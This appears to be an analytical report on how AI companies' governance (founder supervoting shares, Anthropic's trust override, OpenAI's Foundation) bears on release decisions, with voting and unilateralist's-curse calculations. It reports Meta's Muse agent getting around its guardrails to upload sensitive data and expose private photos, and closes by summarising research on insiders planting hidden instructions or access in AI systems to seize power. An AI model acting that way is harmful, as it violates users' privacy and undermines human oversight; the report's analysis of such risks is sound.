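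In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The October agreements put that into effect and added written powers for the Safety and Security Committee. Investors got ordinary stock with no cap on their profits, which was a large concession by the nonprofit because the cap would have mattered most if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

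The founders' emails from 2017 show a quarrel over control. Musk later sued, and the case went to trial in 2026. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. The verdict left the new structure in place.

The attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans far more than Musk did. They could have sued to stop the deal before it closed, whereas Musk was a former donor who now owned a competitor.

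### What protects the Foundation's control now

The Foundation's board could still give up the Class N stock that lets it appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Six votes would be enough if the board decides by simple majority. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice but could not veto the decision.

OpenAI plans to list its shares. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that if the structure kept the company from listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The parties are free to agree on changes. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors might care less about the agreement.

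OpenAI's investors have no direct way to end the Foundation's powers, so the company's structure is hard to change from outside. Insiders can change it fairly easily.

### When Anthropic's founders leave

The Class F share, which gives Anthropic's founders their 50.1%, ends if too few founders remain in Founder LLC. Lichtenberg reported from the October filing that this happens once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained for 90 days. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus added a further 450 days, which begin after 90 consecutive days with fewer than three eligible founders. The company then takes back the share without payment. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

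The two periods add up to 540 days, or almost 18 months. One or two remaining founders could direct a majority of the general vote for that long, unless the charter suspends the share's votes in the meantime.

The founders' power also becomes more concentrated as founders leave, before the sunset begins. The rule requires a majority of the continuing founders, so four of the seven must agree now, but two would be enough if only three remained. If those three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the two could direct 50.1% of the vote even if the third founder and every other shareholder opposed them.

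Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will be split into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, according to Reuters. Companies have used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers. If the trust's share were also gone, a hostile investor with most of the votes would normally need to win elections at two annual meetings in a row to take four of the seven seats.

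The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. If it outlasts the founders' share, the trust will choose most of the directors and the Class A holders will choose the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point. The trust could therefore end up with more power than it has now, unless it is abolished first.

### Overriding Anthropic's trust

Anthropic built an override into the trust from the start. The company said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the thresholds would rise as the trust gained power. It said it had done this because the trust was experimental. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the outside lawyers who drafted the trust, similarly describes it as an attempt to fine-tune corporate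 governance.

The essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on undisclosed terms, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Outsiders could not settle the question because the trust agreement was private. loops found no override in the charter in force in early October 2026, which required the trust's own consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes, to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. loops inferred that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic then filed the agreement with its prospectus as Exhibit 99.1, according to the exhibit list in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

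According to press reports in September 2026, the override requires 85% of the votes. If that means 85% of the general vote, the founders' share supplies 50.1 points and Class A holders must supply the other 34.9, or about 70% of all Class A shares. The founders own some of those shares, so they would need roughly two-thirds of the rest. If a fifth of the other holders did not vote, as happens at Meta, more than 80% of those who did would have to support the founders.

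That would be difficult in a dispute about safety, though investors losing money from a delay might well agree. The trustees would also have time to make their case in public.

Mowshowitz found in the October filing that the founders and employees together could override it, which would be much easier. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if employees vote only as ordinary shareholders, because the founders and employees would then need to own about 70% of Class A between them.

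According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the employees' Class E stock carries votes only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". The most likely explanation is that these matters include changes to the trust, and that the employees' approval has replaced some or all of the investor supermajority that Anthropic used before. If so, the September figure might describe the old rule, a draft, or the threshold for a different route.

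The exact threshold is therefore uncertain, but it is much clearer that an override exists and does not need the trustees' consent. Public investors probably cannot use it alone, because they hold at most 49.9% of the general vote.

If the employees do hold the deciding votes, the outcome depends a lot on who they are. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help the founders remove a cautious trust. But they also own stock, and would be voting when caution was costing them money. Managers have some influence over who receives Class E shares because they decide whom to hire.

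Rijo found in the exhibits that an employee who goes to work for a rival loses Class E stock. The rule keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's future, but a researcher who resigned in protest and joined another AI company would also lose the right to vote against the override.

Dario Amodei may have more votes than his own shares give him. Anthropic's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive vote the shares of charitable stockholders. They would add to his votes in any count that includes Class A shares, though Rijo's account does not give the number of shares they cover.

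### The case that missions drift toward profit

Some scholars expect a company with a public mission to move toward profit whatever its founders intended. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a takeover can cause this, and called it amoral drift. Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders with one share each. A share is worth $100 if the company is run with care and $120 if it is run only for profit, but running it only for profit does $50 of harm to other people for every share. Each shareholder minds a dollar of harm to others half as much as losing a dollar himself.

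If shareholders vote on whether to run the company for profit alone, each compares a $20 gain on his $100 share with harm that bothers him as much as losing $25, so they vote no. But suppose a buyer who does not mind the harm offers $115 for each share. A single shareholder's decision will almost never determine whether the takeover succeeds, so he can make $15 by selling while feeling responsible for almost none of the harm. Nearly everyone sells, and the buyer runs the company for profit alone, even though the shareholders would have voted against it.

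Nobody can take over any of the four AI companies this way, because Zuckerberg, Musk, the Foundation, and Anthropic's founders and trust can all refuse a buyer. But a company can also drift because it needs money and people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argued that investors and employees can push AI companies toward profit despite their unusual structures.

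OpenAI is the best evidence for this. It restructured in 2019 and 2025, both times after needing more capital. In 2023 its directors took Altman back after nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fried told Gioino that nobody ever judged OpenAI's later structure the best possible one, and that it was only the best available given the constraints.

The changes have not all gone in one direction. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit much more power than the December 2024 proposal would have. At Anthropic, the trust went from selecting one of five directors in 2023 to selecting a majority. Drift looks strongest when the people inside a company all want the same change, and outsiders with legal power can slow it.

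### What an override protects against

A mission body can also make bad decisions. Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk". When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

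In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected. Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, as Gioino recounts. Unilever was also facing rising costs that year, so the dispute probably explains only part of the fall.

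In 2022 Unilever bypassed Ben & Jerry's independent directors and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter think the directors hurt both investors and their own cause, and they say the same of the OpenAI board that fired Altman. They count only three companies that have given a mission body this kind of power over investors (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), so any general lesson is tentative.

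Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because, as he understood it before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He expected that even if investors never used this power, fear of dismissal would make trustees back off from plans that investors strongly opposed, but that trustees would still have some influence.

This is close to what the trust's critics complained about. If the trustees back off whenever stockholders object strongly enough, they will be weakest in the costly disputes where they are most needed. Fried accepts that weakness because he worries more about a body that nobody can remove. He points out that a structure has to work for decades, under successors nobody has chosen yet.

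The listing also weakened his argument as it applies to investors. If the founders and employees now control the override, it protects against trustees they consider harmful. But the founders are also the people the trust may need to restrain.

An override is easier to defend if it is slow. A company that wrongly holds back a model loses revenue and delays the benefits to its customers, but it can release the model later. It may be unable to undo a release that turns out to be dangerous. If removing the trustees took a year, the founders could still get rid of a captured or incompetent trust, but they could not use the override to win an argument about next week's launch.

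## The argument that founder control permits patience and caution

Anthropic's founders can override their trust if they gather enough support, but no procedure lets anyone override Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at SpaceX. Defenders of founder control count this as an advantage. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors press companies for near-term returns.
2. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse them.
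3. A founder who can refuse will use that freedom for long-range projects, or to hold back a product that might be dangerous.
4. A company under founder control will therefore be more patient, and more careful with dangerous technology, than one that answers to its investors.

People in other industries have also argued that founder control helps companies pursue long-range projects. *SpaceX dual-class IPO revives debate over founder control and voting rights* (Cygnus, 2026) reports that before SpaceX listed, supporters of Musk's extra votes said reusable rockets and satellites needed unusually stable leadership. The claim that founder control permits caution about danger matters more for AI, and it needs separate evidence.

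### Why an honest founder would want control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) is the best academic version of the argument. Other scholars had mostly assumed that founders want control so that they can divert money or perks to themselves. Goshen and Hamdani argued that a founder who intends to share all profits in proportion to ownership also has a reason to want control. She has a plan that she believes will earn more than the market return, but outsiders cannot fully check it, because explaining it might help competitors or because she may have only her own experience and conviction to support it. They call the value she sees in the plan her "idiosyncratic vision".

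A founder's long-term plan takes years, and the losses often come first. Investors cannot easily tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or not finished, so they want the power to dismiss her or close the business. More disclosure may not resolve this, because people with the same facts can still disagree about what will happen.

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling cars, while Ford insisted on perfecting the design. They eventually shut the firm down. At his second company he resisted the same pressure, and the investors replaced him. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. But Goshen and Hamdani note that the investors who replaced him renamed the second company Cadillac and made a success of the car he had designed. Ford had good reason to value control, but his investors may not have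 been wrong to replace him.

In a 2019 meeting, a recording of which leaked to The Verge, Zuckerberg similarly told employees that he would have been fired several times without voting control. He gave the example of 2006, when Yahoo offered to buy Facebook for about $1 billion, which Meta now earns in roughly nine days.

Ford's quarrel is closer to a dispute over when to release an AI model, because he wanted to wait. Suppose a founder wants to hold a model back for six months to fix its safeguards. The delay would cost the company $5 billion in sales. Releasing the model now carries some chance of a disaster that would cost the company $80 billion, and the delay would remove that risk. The delay benefits shareholders if the chance of disaster is above 6.25% (5 divided by 80).

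The founder has talked to the testers and puts the chance at 10%, so she expects the delay to save $3 billion on balance. The investors cannot see the tests, because publishing them would show attackers what to try. They guess 4%, which would mean the delay loses $1.8 billion. The founder can wait if she controls the company, but otherwise she may have to release the model or lose her job.

The founder also gets her way if the estimates are reversed. If the investors fear a 10% chance and she believes it is 4%, she releases the model and they cannot stop her.

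This reasoning also doesn't justify a delay that permanently costs shareholders money in order to protect strangers, because Goshen and Hamdani define a vision as a plan that the founder expects to earn above-market returns for all shareholders. Suppose the founder agreed that the chance of disaster was only 4%, but a disaster would also cost outsiders $300 billion. If she cared only about returns, she would release the model. Her votes would protect the outsiders only if she was willing to lose money for them.

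The theory's core case is also a founder who holds most of the equity as well as most of the votes, and therefore bears most of the losses from her mistakes. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, and Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of their company.

### What investors in AI press for

Investors in AI companies press for returns, but they have been more willing to wait than the argument assumes. They paid $75 billion for SpaceX shares that carried less than 1% of the votes, while the company's AI segment was losing billions of dollars a year. Private investors have been patient too. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), venture capitalists have funded so much of companies' growth that a stock market listing has commonly been a chance for them to cash out. Founders therefore reach the market without having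 sold much of their control.

Shareholders have complained about the spending. Meta's shares fell 11% after its results in October 2025, and 9% and 8% after the two reports before October 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's market commentary *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). The commentary attributed the falls to spending, though each report also contained other news. In October 2026 the shares rose after strong results, then lost most of the gain when Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that serving more users of its Muse agent would take significant investment.

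Investors reacted differently to the launch of Muse itself, which can send emails, make payments and book travel for users. Its success in September helped give Meta its best month on the stock market since 2022, according to Ekonomist's *Gelirleri yüzde 26 arttı, hisseleri coştu* (2026), a Turkish report based on CNBC's coverage.

Some investors also have reasons to want more risk. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), hedge fund managers typically keep a share of the gains they make for clients, which gives them a strong incentive to chase very high returns. At OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity all pressed for Sam Altman's return as chief executive after the board had tried to check him, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

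A founder may therefore need protection from shareholders who object to expensive projects or delayed launches. The evidence of shareholder pressure against delays is thinner, because listed AI companies have had few long and costly delays for investors to react to.

### How free a founder with a majority is

Zuckerberg's voting majority protects his job and gives him the last word on strategy. He still has some reason to listen to investors he could outvote, because no one has to buy Meta's shares or accept them as pay.

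Zuckerberg did listen to investors in 2022. That October Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter Capital owned Meta stock, published an open letter asking the company to cut its staff costs by a fifth, trim its capital spending and limit its metaverse investment to $5 billion a year. Later that week the share price fell by about a quarter in one day. In November Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people, and he then declared 2023 a "year of efficiency".

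Zuckerberg gave way on staffing but kept the project he cared about most, the metaverse, a plan for shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets and glasses. Reality Labs, the division building it, lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023, more than three times Gerstner's limit. This is fairly good evidence that a founder with a voting majority can refuse investors.

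His freedom also depends on Meta's cash. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion and it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects (Meta, 2026). This spending had nearly doubled in a year, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a gap of that size for almost ten years, but Li's warning suggests the gap may grow.

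Meta is preparing to raise money without giving up votes. In October it announced non-voting Class C stock, which will begin in January 2027 with one new share for each existing one. Meta says the stock will help it raise capital, pay staff and buy other businesses, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations*. Buyers could still offer less for the shares if they disliked Zuckerberg's plans.

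### Long-range bets and caution

Reality Labs is the clearest case of founder control protecting a long-range project. Its annual losses from 2020 to 2025 add up to about $84 billion. Meta expects the division to lose another $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it lost more than $9 for every dollar of revenue.

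Very few hired chief executives could have kept this up for seven years. The project may still pay off, since Meta plans to put Muse on its smart glasses. Or it may be an example of what critics worry about, which CLS Blue Sky Blog describes as a founder pursuing a costly and fanciful vision that increases his personal impact while exposing the company to excessive risk. Through his stake, Zuckerberg bears only about 13 cents of each dollar lost, or roughly $14 billion of the total by the end of 2026.

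His spending on AI is much larger. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 alone. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on the podcast *Access* that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of being too slow to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was greater.

That remark is good evidence of patience about profit. A chief executive who feared being fired would probably not speak so calmly about wasting hundreds of billions of dollars. But Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta had to hurry, and a founder who is willing to wait a decade for a return can still be in a rush to build the product.

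The same votes let a founder take risks or be cautious, so evidence that he uses them for one is not evidence that he would use them for the other. Suppose a founder can lose $20 billion a year without being dismissed. He can spend the money on chips to train the next model sooner, or he can forgo the same amount in sales while his staff test the current one for longer. Reality Labs and Meta's data centers show that Zuckerberg uses his freedom to spend. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies with dual-class stock have beaten comparable stocks in their first three years, but higher returns to investors are not evidence of caution either.

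### The delay of Muse

Meta's decision to delay Muse is the best evidence that Zuckerberg also uses his freedom for caution. On 15 September 2026 he wrote on X that Meta had postponed the release by several months for further safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Some reports call Muse a model, but the product Meta delayed was the agent.

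A Reuters report from the day of the launch, a week before Zuckerberg's post, supports him on the timing. In *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*, published in The Straits Times, Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said that the company had put off the release in April to make Muse more secure. Meta launched it on 8 September, about five months later. Shah said the extra work had brought Muse up to Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance.

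Employees testing Muse were less sure. In internal posts that Reuters saw, some reported that week that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission. One described an agent that, when asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Others found Muse very useful, including one who had used it to arrange a honeymoon. Meta launched it anyway, at first only in the United States.

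The posts show that Meta ended the delay while people inside the company were still reporting serious flaws. They do not prove that it launched too early, because testers look for failures and every agent of this kind has some.

The delay also probably did not depend on founder control. Muse's known dangers were leaked data and unwanted payments, which would have hurt Meta's own users and probably brought lawsuits. Any competent manager might postpone such a product, with or without a voting majority. These accounts give no sign that investors objected, so Zuckerberg may not have needed his votes to overrule them.

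Zuckerberg wrote that companies will be careful because AI developers would face serious legal and financial consequences for harm, and because users would abandon systems that did not act in line with their intentions. Both incentives apply equally to a company run by a hired chief executive. They are weakest for disasters that would cost more than the company is worth.

Zuckerberg also concluded that the industry does not need to slow down together. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* reports his view that a company that considers its model unsafe should delay or halt it without waiting for competitors to agree. He added that outside experts and critics were already reviewing the work of Meta's AI laboratory, and that Meta was using most of its computing power to serve users, which he considered safer than using it to advance its internal systems.

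Zuckerberg is right that a company can act alone, and a founder with a majority of the votes can do so more easily than most. But he might not want to if he still believes being slow is the greater risk. Meta probably didn't lose its place among the leading developers by postponing an email assistant for five months, but it might if it held back its best model for a year, and his votes would not protect him from competitors who kept going.

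### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic uses the same argument to justify the share that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the general vote. According to a Reuters article on KSL.com, the company had warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people, and it set out to protect its leaders from investor pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* also connects the plan to the company's safety mission.

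In Goshen and Hamdani's account, a founder asks investors to wait because she expects to make them richer. Anthropic went further, telling buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with their long-term financial interests. If its founders mean this, their votes could protect the public in the example where a disaster would cost outsiders $300 billion.

In the same prospectus, Anthropic also claims a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", according to Reuters. If safety usually made its models better, the founders would rarely have to choose between the mission and the share price and would seldom need protection from investors. The special share therefore matters most if that claim is sometimes false.

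The founders' share is too new to have a track record. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, months before it created the share, so it took at least one costly precaution without that protection. A listed company may face more pressure than a private one with a few chosen investors, which is a fair reason to add protection when a company lists.

Anthropic's position on slowing down also suggests that investors are not the main obstacle. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic would not slow down alone, its seven founders think they have to keep pace with competitors even though investors cannot outvote them.

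### Investors as a brake

The most serious objection is that protecting a founder from impatient investors also protects him from investors who worry about recklessness. Shareholders can lose a great deal from a reckless release, and at an ordinary company they could elect directors who would prevent another. At Meta they can ask for more caution, but they can't outvote the founder.

According to Reuters, Meta pushed back for years against shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to about $18.6 billion to resolve litigation over teenagers' mental health and social media. It recorded $9.9 billion of this as a cost in the third quarter. Its operating income fell by 37% from a year earlier, but would have risen without that charge.

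In this dispute, the shareholders took a longer view than Zuckerberg did. They warned about a danger that took years to become expensive, and although he was free to plan decades ahead, he did not act on the warning in time to avoid the settlement. His stake will bear about $2.5 billion of the full amount, and other shareholders will bear about $16 billion.

Defenders of founder control can reply that investors have rarely done much to make companies safer. xAI's investors kept funding it after it dropped its public benefit status. OpenAI's investors helped to defeat the directors who fired Altman. Meta's shareholders rebelled in 2022 over the cost of the metaverse. Even at companies without a controlling founder, worried shareholders are usually outvoted. At Apple, a 2024 proposal for a report on the company's use of AI won about 37% of the vote.

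This reply is partly right. Investors usually know less about a model's dangers than the people who built it, and limited liability shields them from the largest losses. But the record at founder-controlled companies is weak evidence of what investors would do with real power, because a fund manager gains little by studying a safety proposal that cannot pass. A vote of 37% is also large enough to worry a chief executive whom shareholders can replace.

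Investors can slow a company even if they don't care about safety. If Meta's outside shareholders had been able to cap its spending, it would probably have bought fewer chips and trained its largest models later. The same shareholders might also have rushed Muse out in April. Founder control removes both the pressure to spend less and the pressure to release sooner. For a founder who thinks slowness is the greater danger, freedom from spending limits may have mattered more.

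Meta's new stock will weaken shareholders' check on the company a little further. Under a longstanding federal rule, only investors whose shares can vote on a proposal may submit it. Someone who buys only nonvoting Class C stock will share in the cost of the next settlement but will be unable to submit a proposal warning of risks.

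## The argument against one person's view of risk deciding

A founder whom investors cannot overrule can release a model, or hold it back, based on his own estimate of the danger. Critics object on three grounds. One person makes more mistakes than a group does. When several companies could release similar models, the most optimistic company decides for everybody. And it would be dangerous for one person to control very powerful AI even if he never misjudged a risk.

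### One judge or five

Suppose a founder decides whether each new model is safe to release, and he is wrong 20% of the time. Now suppose five people vote instead, each of them also wrong 20% of the time. The majority goes wrong only when at least three of the five do. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five people are wrong. The group is wrong about 6% of the time, less than a third as often as the founder. A group of seven such people would be wrong about 3% of the time.

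This is an example of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that each person is right more than half the time. Voting makes things worse when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because a model behaves better in tests than in use. If each of five people is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

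Defenders of founder control could answer that a great founder has better judgment than the people around him, but he would need to be much better to justify deciding alone. A founder who is wrong 5% of the time still does better by voting with four independent colleagues who are each wrong 20% of the time, because the majority will be wrong only 3.5% of the time. He does better alone only if he is wrong less than about 3.2% of the time. Goshen and Hamdani would keep investors out of such decisions because the founder cannot show them the evidence. That reason does not apply to directors, who can read confidential test results.

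A founder can get the same benefit without giving up any votes by asking four good advisers and following the majority. But nothing obliges him to ask them or to follow their advice when he is sure they are wrong.

### Judges who think alike

Voting helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If all five people rely on the same flawed report or assumption in some fraction of decisions, they are right or wrong together in those decisions, and voting helps only in the rest, where they judge independently.

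| Share of decisions in which all five think alike | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| A quarter | 9.3% |
| Half | 12.9% |
| Three-quarters | 16.4% |
| All | 20% |

Loyalty has a similar effect. If the founder sits on the committee of five and one colleague always votes with him, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If two colleagues always do, he controls three votes and the committee is wrong as often as he is. A founder who chooses the members therefore needs only two loyal ones to control the committee's decisions.

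None of the four companies comes close to the independent case. Anthropic's seven founders worked together at OpenAI and have run a company together for more than five years, so they probably share many assumptions about AI. The five members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have more varied backgrounds, but they depend on the same managers for their test results. Adding Paul Christiano probably helped the committee more than adding a sixth person with a business career would have, because he is likely to make different mistakes from the others.

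According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said in August that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. This would be an improvement, because people other than Zuckerberg would help judge whether a model should be released. But the board may not have the power to stop a release, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect its members.

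He has also supported outside evaluators. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as wanting a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". Diversity is the useful part of this proposal, for the reason given in the table. But evaluators can only advise, so a founder who disagrees with all of them can still go ahead.

### The most optimistic developer

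Better judgment inside one company does not determine what other companies do. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects them all. Even if most of them see that a step is harmful, it happens if one of them mistakenly thinks it is a good idea. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have brought in wild rabbits. Austin thought they would do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

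Suppose N developers could each release a dangerous kind of model, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, the probability P that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, P is about 65%.

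Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that everyone wants the common good and that people's errors are random, as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The result is still biased because only the highest estimate counts. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

This problem applies to every kind of company in this report, because the formula depends only on the error rate, p, and the number of developers. A trust that misjudges a model in good faith will release it, just as a founder would. Mission-bound control helps only to the extent that it lowers p, and each company can lower only its own error rate.

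If one of the five developers gives its release decisions to five independent people, each wrong 10% of the time, its error rate falls from 10% to 0.9%. The table shows how much this improvement at one company affects everyone else.

| Developers with a committee of five independent judges | Chance that someone releases the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One | 35% |
| All five | 4% |

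Even a company that never made a mistake would lower the figure only to 34%. The benefit depends on the kind of harm. If one release is enough to do all the damage, for example by spreading a method of making a weapon, the careful company achieves rather little. If each release does separate damage, eliminating one company's errors cuts the expected harm by nearly a fifth.

Thinking alike makes a committee less useful, but it has a mixed effect when companies decide separately. If all five companies relied on the same evaluator and always reached the same verdict, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would be 10% instead of 41%. But if the evaluator wrongly approved a release, all five would go ahead at once.

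### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, discount their own optimism, or defer to a group decision. The discount can be large. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each developer is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. If four developers independently judge it dangerous and a fifth judges it safe, the odds that it is dangerous are 729 to 1. The fifth should conclude that it made a mistake, however convincing its own tests look.

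In practice the fifth developer may not know what the others concluded. Rivals hold models back for many reasons, including bugs and a shortage of chips, so their delay is weak evidence of danger. Bostrom and colleagues therefore work out how cautious a developer should be without knowing the others' conclusions. Under their assumptions, each of four developers should act only if its estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least one standard deviation of its usual error. A majority vote among the developers does better still, and comes close to what someone who knew the truth would achieve, provided the developers' biases are at least partly independent.

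Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal for a coordinated slowdown was an attempt at this kind of group decision. Zuckerberg rejected it, writing that every lab had "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" to train its models safely (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Under that rule, the most optimistic lab sets the risk for everyone. Zuckerberg also relies on legal liability, but this only partly solves the problem. A company that fears lawsuits may test more carefully, which lowers p, but it will still go ahead when it sincerely believes its model is safe.

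Another objection is that, historically, many advances came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably would not have. They reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the failures, and that past societies were so deferential that some excess boldness did them good. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them.

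Neither side can prove its case with anecdotes. A dangerous AI release differs from Ellsberg's leak because the developer gains from the release, whereas Ellsberg risked prison. An employee who leaks a suppressed safety report is much more like Ellsberg, and the argument for caution about releases does not require a company to silence him.

The curse is also not in itself an argument against having one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group could avoid it by letting its tallest member decide, because with only one estimate there is no tendency to pick the highest. By the same logic, putting one person in charge of every AI company would avoid it. Giving one person control on a smaller scale had already alarmed OpenAI's founders.

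### The founders' quarrel over control

In 2017 the leaders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and began negotiating over a for-profit company with Elon Musk, a co-founder and major funder. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted a majority of the equity and to be chief executive.

On 13 September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people. On a board of 16 he would have about a quarter of the influence, which he called the least he would be comfortable with.

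A week later Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, sent Musk an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They warned that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had told them he did not want to control it, but had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They pointed out that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They thought it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose, when they could design one that prevented it.

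The email contains two arguments that apply to any founder. The first is that a founder's good intentions today are weak protection, because the founder may want to keep control once AGI is a real prospect. The second is that colleagues' power to resign is also weak protection. Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on course to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it, so their departure would not stop it.

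Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He resigned as co-chair the following February.

OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing it, under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", so the selection favors its side. In a later post, *The truth Elon left out*, it again blamed the failure of the talks on his demand for absolute control. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an outside compilation, combines OpenAI's selection with emails released in the court case. Another reason to trust the email of 20 September is that its writers were trying to persuade Musk in private, before there was a lawsuit.

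Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out that, in the same email, Sutskever and Brockman said they had not been able to fully trust Sam Altman's judgments either. As Musk's colleagues, they were the people best placed to refuse him, but they admitted that they had not objected sooner because they were thinking about what their equity would be worth in two or three years.

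Musk's control of SpaceX goes far beyond what he asked for in 2017, and it apparently has no end date.

### How one person could use AI to seize power

The founders were worried about a person's motives. Even a founder who judged every risk correctly could use a powerful system for his own ends.

Researchers have since described how this might happen. In the most extreme case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), nearly all global power ends up with one country, one company or "even just one person". If AI systems ran an army, insiders could plant instructions or hidden access in them and later take command. Alternatively, a company with a temporary technical lead could make it permanent by filing patents on an enormous scale or using its influence to shape regulation.

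*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario much closer to a company's daily life. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the firm's next system before anyone else, and use it to gather power. Importantly, they need very few people to do this. The leader of an ordinary coup needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or inform on him. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer has to persuade them.

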